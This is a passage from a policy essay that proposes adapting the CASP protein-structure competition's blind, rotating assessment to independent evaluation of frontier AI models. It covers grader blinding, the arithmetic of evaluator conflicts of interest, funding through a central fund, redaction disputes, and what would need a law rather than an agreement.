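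AI models have recognizable writing styles, so the blinding could fail. The office could check by asking graders to guess which developer's model produced each transcript. If graders read 100 transcripts, divided evenly among four developers, random guessing would get about 25 right, with a standard error of √(100 × 0.25 × 0.75), or about 4.3. More than about 34 correct guesses would suggest that they recognized some of the models. The office could then have another program reword the transcripts, although this might remove details that matter.

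Blinding would not work for the final judgment about risk, because that judgment depends on the company's safeguards and on how the company uses the model. A judge who knows those facts will usually be able to tell which company it is.

### Limits on discretion, and what the public gets

CASP can leave its assessors some discretion because readers have the scores and can recalculate the ranking. AI evaluators have more discretion and face fewer checks. For example, METR's three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol differed widely, and readers do not have the data to try another method.

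Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, suggest that evaluators write a plan before testing, naming the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed for a conclusion. Evaluators could change the plan later if they recorded and justified the change, and their report would separate the planned tests from anything they explored afterwards.

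This would have been useful for Sol, because METR could have named the main estimate in advance and still reported the other two. A plan should leave embedded evaluators free to follow up surprises, which is part of their value, and separating planned results from later ones allows this. CASP also applies the previous round's criteria, and a scoring office could easily do the same by running last year's rules on this year's transcripts.

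Public analysis is harder to copy, because AI developers usually have the right to redact some of it. Anthropic's recent terms with METR come closer to CASP's practice than most. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that six METR employees now work at Anthropic and that the company cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR thinks Anthropic has removed too much, it can say so publicly without revealing the redacted material.

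Readers would still have to decide whom to believe in such a dispute. A third party that could read the redacted passages would be better able to settle it.

### How many evaluators does rotation need?

CASP can rotate its assessors because it draws on a large research field and because the Prediction Center keeps the tools between rounds. Kalkar and colleagues say that the pool of qualified AI evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the developers' staff and contractors. Anthropic currently works with METR, Accenture and SecureBio, which studies biological risks. OpenAI's November pilots involve METR and three others. Of these six organizations, only METR works with both companies.

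Conflicts of interest can quickly use up a pool of this size. Suppose there are eight evaluators and four developers, and each evaluator has conflicts with all but one developer. If eligibility is spread evenly, each developer has two eligible evaluators. A rule against appointing the same evaluator twice in a row excludes one of them, so the other gets the job without a random draw, and the developer knows in advance who it will be.

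If each of the eight evaluators has a conflict with only one developer, each can work for the other three. That gives 24 possible assignments, or six eligible evaluators for each developer, and the bar on reappointment reduces the six to five. In general, if *E* evaluators each have conflicts with *c* of *D* developers, the number eligible for each developer is *E* × (*D* − *c*) / *D*.

| Conflicts per evaluator | Eligible evaluators per developer | Left after barring the previous one |
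|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 7 |
| 1 | 6 | 5 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 |

With eight evaluators, cutting each one's conflicts from three to two would allow a draw among three evaluators. If each kept three conflicts, the same draw would take 16 evaluators. In a young field, persuading evaluators to give up some of their business with developers is probably quicker than doubling the number of evaluators.

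With one conflict each, the four developers could also be evaluated at the same time. Each would have five eligible evaluators, and the other three developers would take at most three of them, leaving at least two for a draw.

Real conflicts are unlikely to be spread evenly. The developers that cooperate most with outsiders have the most ties, so they may have the fewest eligible evaluators. The number of eligible evaluators also depends on what counts as a conflict. If past evaluations counted, even unpaid ones, METR could no longer assess OpenAI or Anthropic. It would be better to count money, shares and recent or planned jobs, and to deal with past evaluations through the bar on consecutive appointments.

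### An arrangement that could work

CASP divides the work between permanent staff, who handle data and scoring, and visiting assessors, who interpret the results. AI evaluation could do the same. Gathering the evidence takes rare technical skills and deep access, but assessors mainly need good judgment and no stake in the result. They could come from universities, government institutes and other evaluation organizations, so many more people could do this job than the technical work.

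A central body would assign and pay the evaluators and judges. Kalkar and colleagues describe a system in which one organization would decide which evaluators are qualified, and a separately managed fund would collect fees from developers, choose an evaluator for each assessment and pay it in stages as it finished the work. A developer could object to an evaluator by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications, but could not choose one.

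The four researchers' main reason is the history of credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid agencies to rate their securities and could go to another agency if one didn't give them the top rating. All four researchers belong to the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, and evaluators would benefit from a guaranteed source of income. Still, in the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, which tested a similar change, auditors reported more truthfully.

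Kalkar and colleagues would have evaluators compete by submitting plans, and possibly take turns when several qualify. A random draw among evaluators whose plans meet a minimum standard might be safer, because the best-known evaluator could otherwise win every time and the fund's managers could favor people they knew. A draw might sometimes pass over the strongest plan, but this would matter less if the standard were high.

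For a new model, the scoring office would first run its standard tests and record the results. Graders would then score coded transcripts by rules that the judges had approved before seeing any results. Embedded staff would separately report on the company's safeguards, incidents and internal use of the model. As in CASP, the judges would present their findings on the coded material before learning which model was which. They would then combine all the evidence into a conclusion about risk. Embedded staff who had helped a company fix its monitoring would therefore not have to judge their own advice.

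The judges could publish their findings in two stages. When the developer released the model, the judges would publish their conclusions, describe the access they had and say whether any redaction affected the result. They would withhold supporting details that could help an attacker until the developer had fixed the weakness, or until a set date. The conclusions should not be delayed, because people need them to decide whether to use the model. Some details, such as instructions for making a weapon, should never be published, but the judges could give those to a government.

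The judges and the developer would sometimes disagree about what is too dangerous to publish or what evidence the judges may see. Kalkar and colleagues propose an arbitrator with the final word on disputes over access, and the same arbitrator could rule on redactions. They also recommend that evaluators be able to report that the evidence was insufficient. A developer could then not pass by withholding information.

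### Objections and replies

Some developers may doubt that outsiders have the skill or security clearance to judge their models, and the doubt about skill is reasonable. Charnock and colleagues write that judging whether today's methods of controlling models will still work on more capable ones takes expertise comparable to a senior researcher's. Many senior researchers work for the developers. Kalkar and colleagues add that there are not yet criteria or institutions for certifying AI evaluators.

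The scoring office could at least test the evaluators it has. Forensic laboratories sometimes slip test samples into routine work, so that analysts do not know which cases are real. The office could likewise include transcripts with a known problem among the coded ones and count how many the graders catch. Government institutes could run the few tests that involve classified information and give the judges a summary, so the judges would not need clearance.

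Developers also worry about trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues argue that working on site can be safer than testing remotely, because the developer does not have to send passwords or other credentials over the internet. Evaluators can use company computers that log their activity. In American patent cases, experts read an opponent's source code on secured computers and may not take copies away, and every inspection is logged. Evaluators could also agree to wait before joining a competitor, as some senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Under strict terms, evaluators might pose less risk than the company's own employees, who may be free to join a rival immediately.

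Rotating judges among developers makes this problem worse, though. Clubic reports that Anthropic normally withholds the design of its models from evaluators because they may also work for other companies, as rotating judges would. The judges should therefore rely on evidence collected and checked by embedded staff, who would stay with one developer for a fixed term. Judges should see the most sensitive material only when a conclusion depends on it.

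Another objection is that rotation loses knowledge, because new evaluators have to learn how each company's systems work. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that rotation sacrifices continuity. Keeping the same scoring office and embedded staff would preserve most of this knowledge. Replacing only half of the judges each year would preserve some of the rest, much as CASP's RNA category has changed assessors gradually.

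Keeping the same staff in place can also make them less critical, because they grow familiar with the developer. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work at the developer should regularly review the embedded staff's findings. According to Clubic, METR already keeps its team at Anthropic separate from its researchers who work with the company on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets and may keep those projects from influencing the assessment, although both groups still work for METR.

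The objection that participation is voluntary is harder to answer. CASP is voluntary too, but a group that wants recognition for its method has to enter. AI developers get little credit for being tested for dangerous behavior, and they can decline when they expect a bad result. Charnock and colleagues warn that publishing findings could also expose well-intentioned companies to lawsuits and bad publicity, while companies that refuse to take part escape both.

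Promises alone may not be enough. Sam Altman pledged in September that OpenAI would give evaluators employee-like access. Mowshowitz judges that the November agreements fall short of this, though he welcomes them as a start and hopes OpenAI will go further. Customers could put some pressure on developers by refusing to buy models that have not been through the central body, and insurers could charge more to cover those models. Neither measure would affect a model that a company uses only internally.

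CASP's two-year rounds would be too slow for frontier AI, but blind tests can run more often, as CAMEO's weekly targets show. Kalkar and colleagues put the average time between a leading developer's model releases at about two months, so a developer could release about 12 models in one CASP cycle. Even an assessment every six months would miss most releases.

The scoring office could test every model as it became available, while judges served one-year terms and covered about six releases from each developer. Charnock and colleagues recommend that embedded evaluators work continuously, publish a detailed report at least every three months, and investigate separately after a serious incident. American regulators already work this way in other industries. For example, every nuclear plant has at least two resident inspectors.

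Some parts of the arrangement would be too slow for frontier AI releases. Two months is too short to peer review a full analysis, and drawing judges at random for every release would take time. It would be better to draw them once a year. They would then publish a short report on each release and, at the end of their term, a longer one that other specialists could review.

### What needs a law and what needs only an agreement

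Developers and evaluators could set up much of this themselves, as the table shows.

| Part of the arrangement | What an agreement could do | What only a law could do |
|---|---|---|
| Assigning evaluators | Let a central body choose for the developers that sign | Make every large developer accept its choice |
| Paying evaluators | Pool voluntary contributions for several years | Collect fees from developers that would rather not pay |
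| Scoring office | Run tests for the developers that sign | Require access to all frontier models, including those used only internally |
| Coded grading and plans written in advance | Everything | Nothing essential |
| Rotation and waiting periods | Limit terms and restrict new jobs through contracts | Apply the same limits to evaluators that work outside the agreement |
| Disputes over access and redactions | Let an arbitrator decide while the agreement lasts | Keep the decision binding if a developer leaves |
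| Legal protection for evaluators | Stop the developer from suing them | Limit lawsuits by others |

Coded grading would be the simplest first step, because a single evaluator could do it now with transcripts it already has. Two developers could then agree to share a scoring office. Neither step would require developers to give up choosing their evaluators, the change they are likely to resist most.

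A voluntary fund could give evaluators some protection from the companies that pay for it. Meta did something similar for its Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews the company's decisions about what users may post. According to Kalkar and colleagues, Meta initially put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to support the board for six years. The trust holds the members' contracts, which nobody can end without the agreement of separate trustees. Meta could not take the money back if it disliked a decision, but the board still depends on the company for more funding.

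A compulsory fee would remove that dependence. American drug companies have paid fees toward the Food and Drug Administration's drug reviews since 1992, and the agency decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Publicly traded companies must also help fund the board that oversees their auditors. In AI, a few developers would pay nearly all the fees, so a single refusal could leave the budget far short. The law would therefore need to let the fund collect unpaid fees and keep a reserve.

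The Illinois law lets each developer choose its auditor. A bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, the FRONTIER AI Act, would require the largest developers to undergo an assessment every six months by evaluators that the Department of Commerce licenses. A license shows that an evaluator is qualified, but to reproduce CASP's separation between competitors and judges, a law would also have to stop developers from choosing among the licensed evaluators.

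An American law could not easily compel a foreign developer to take part. The scoring office could still test foreign models that anyone can download, as METR did with DeepSeek and Qwen. But it would have no access before release and would learn little about how the developer used its models internally.
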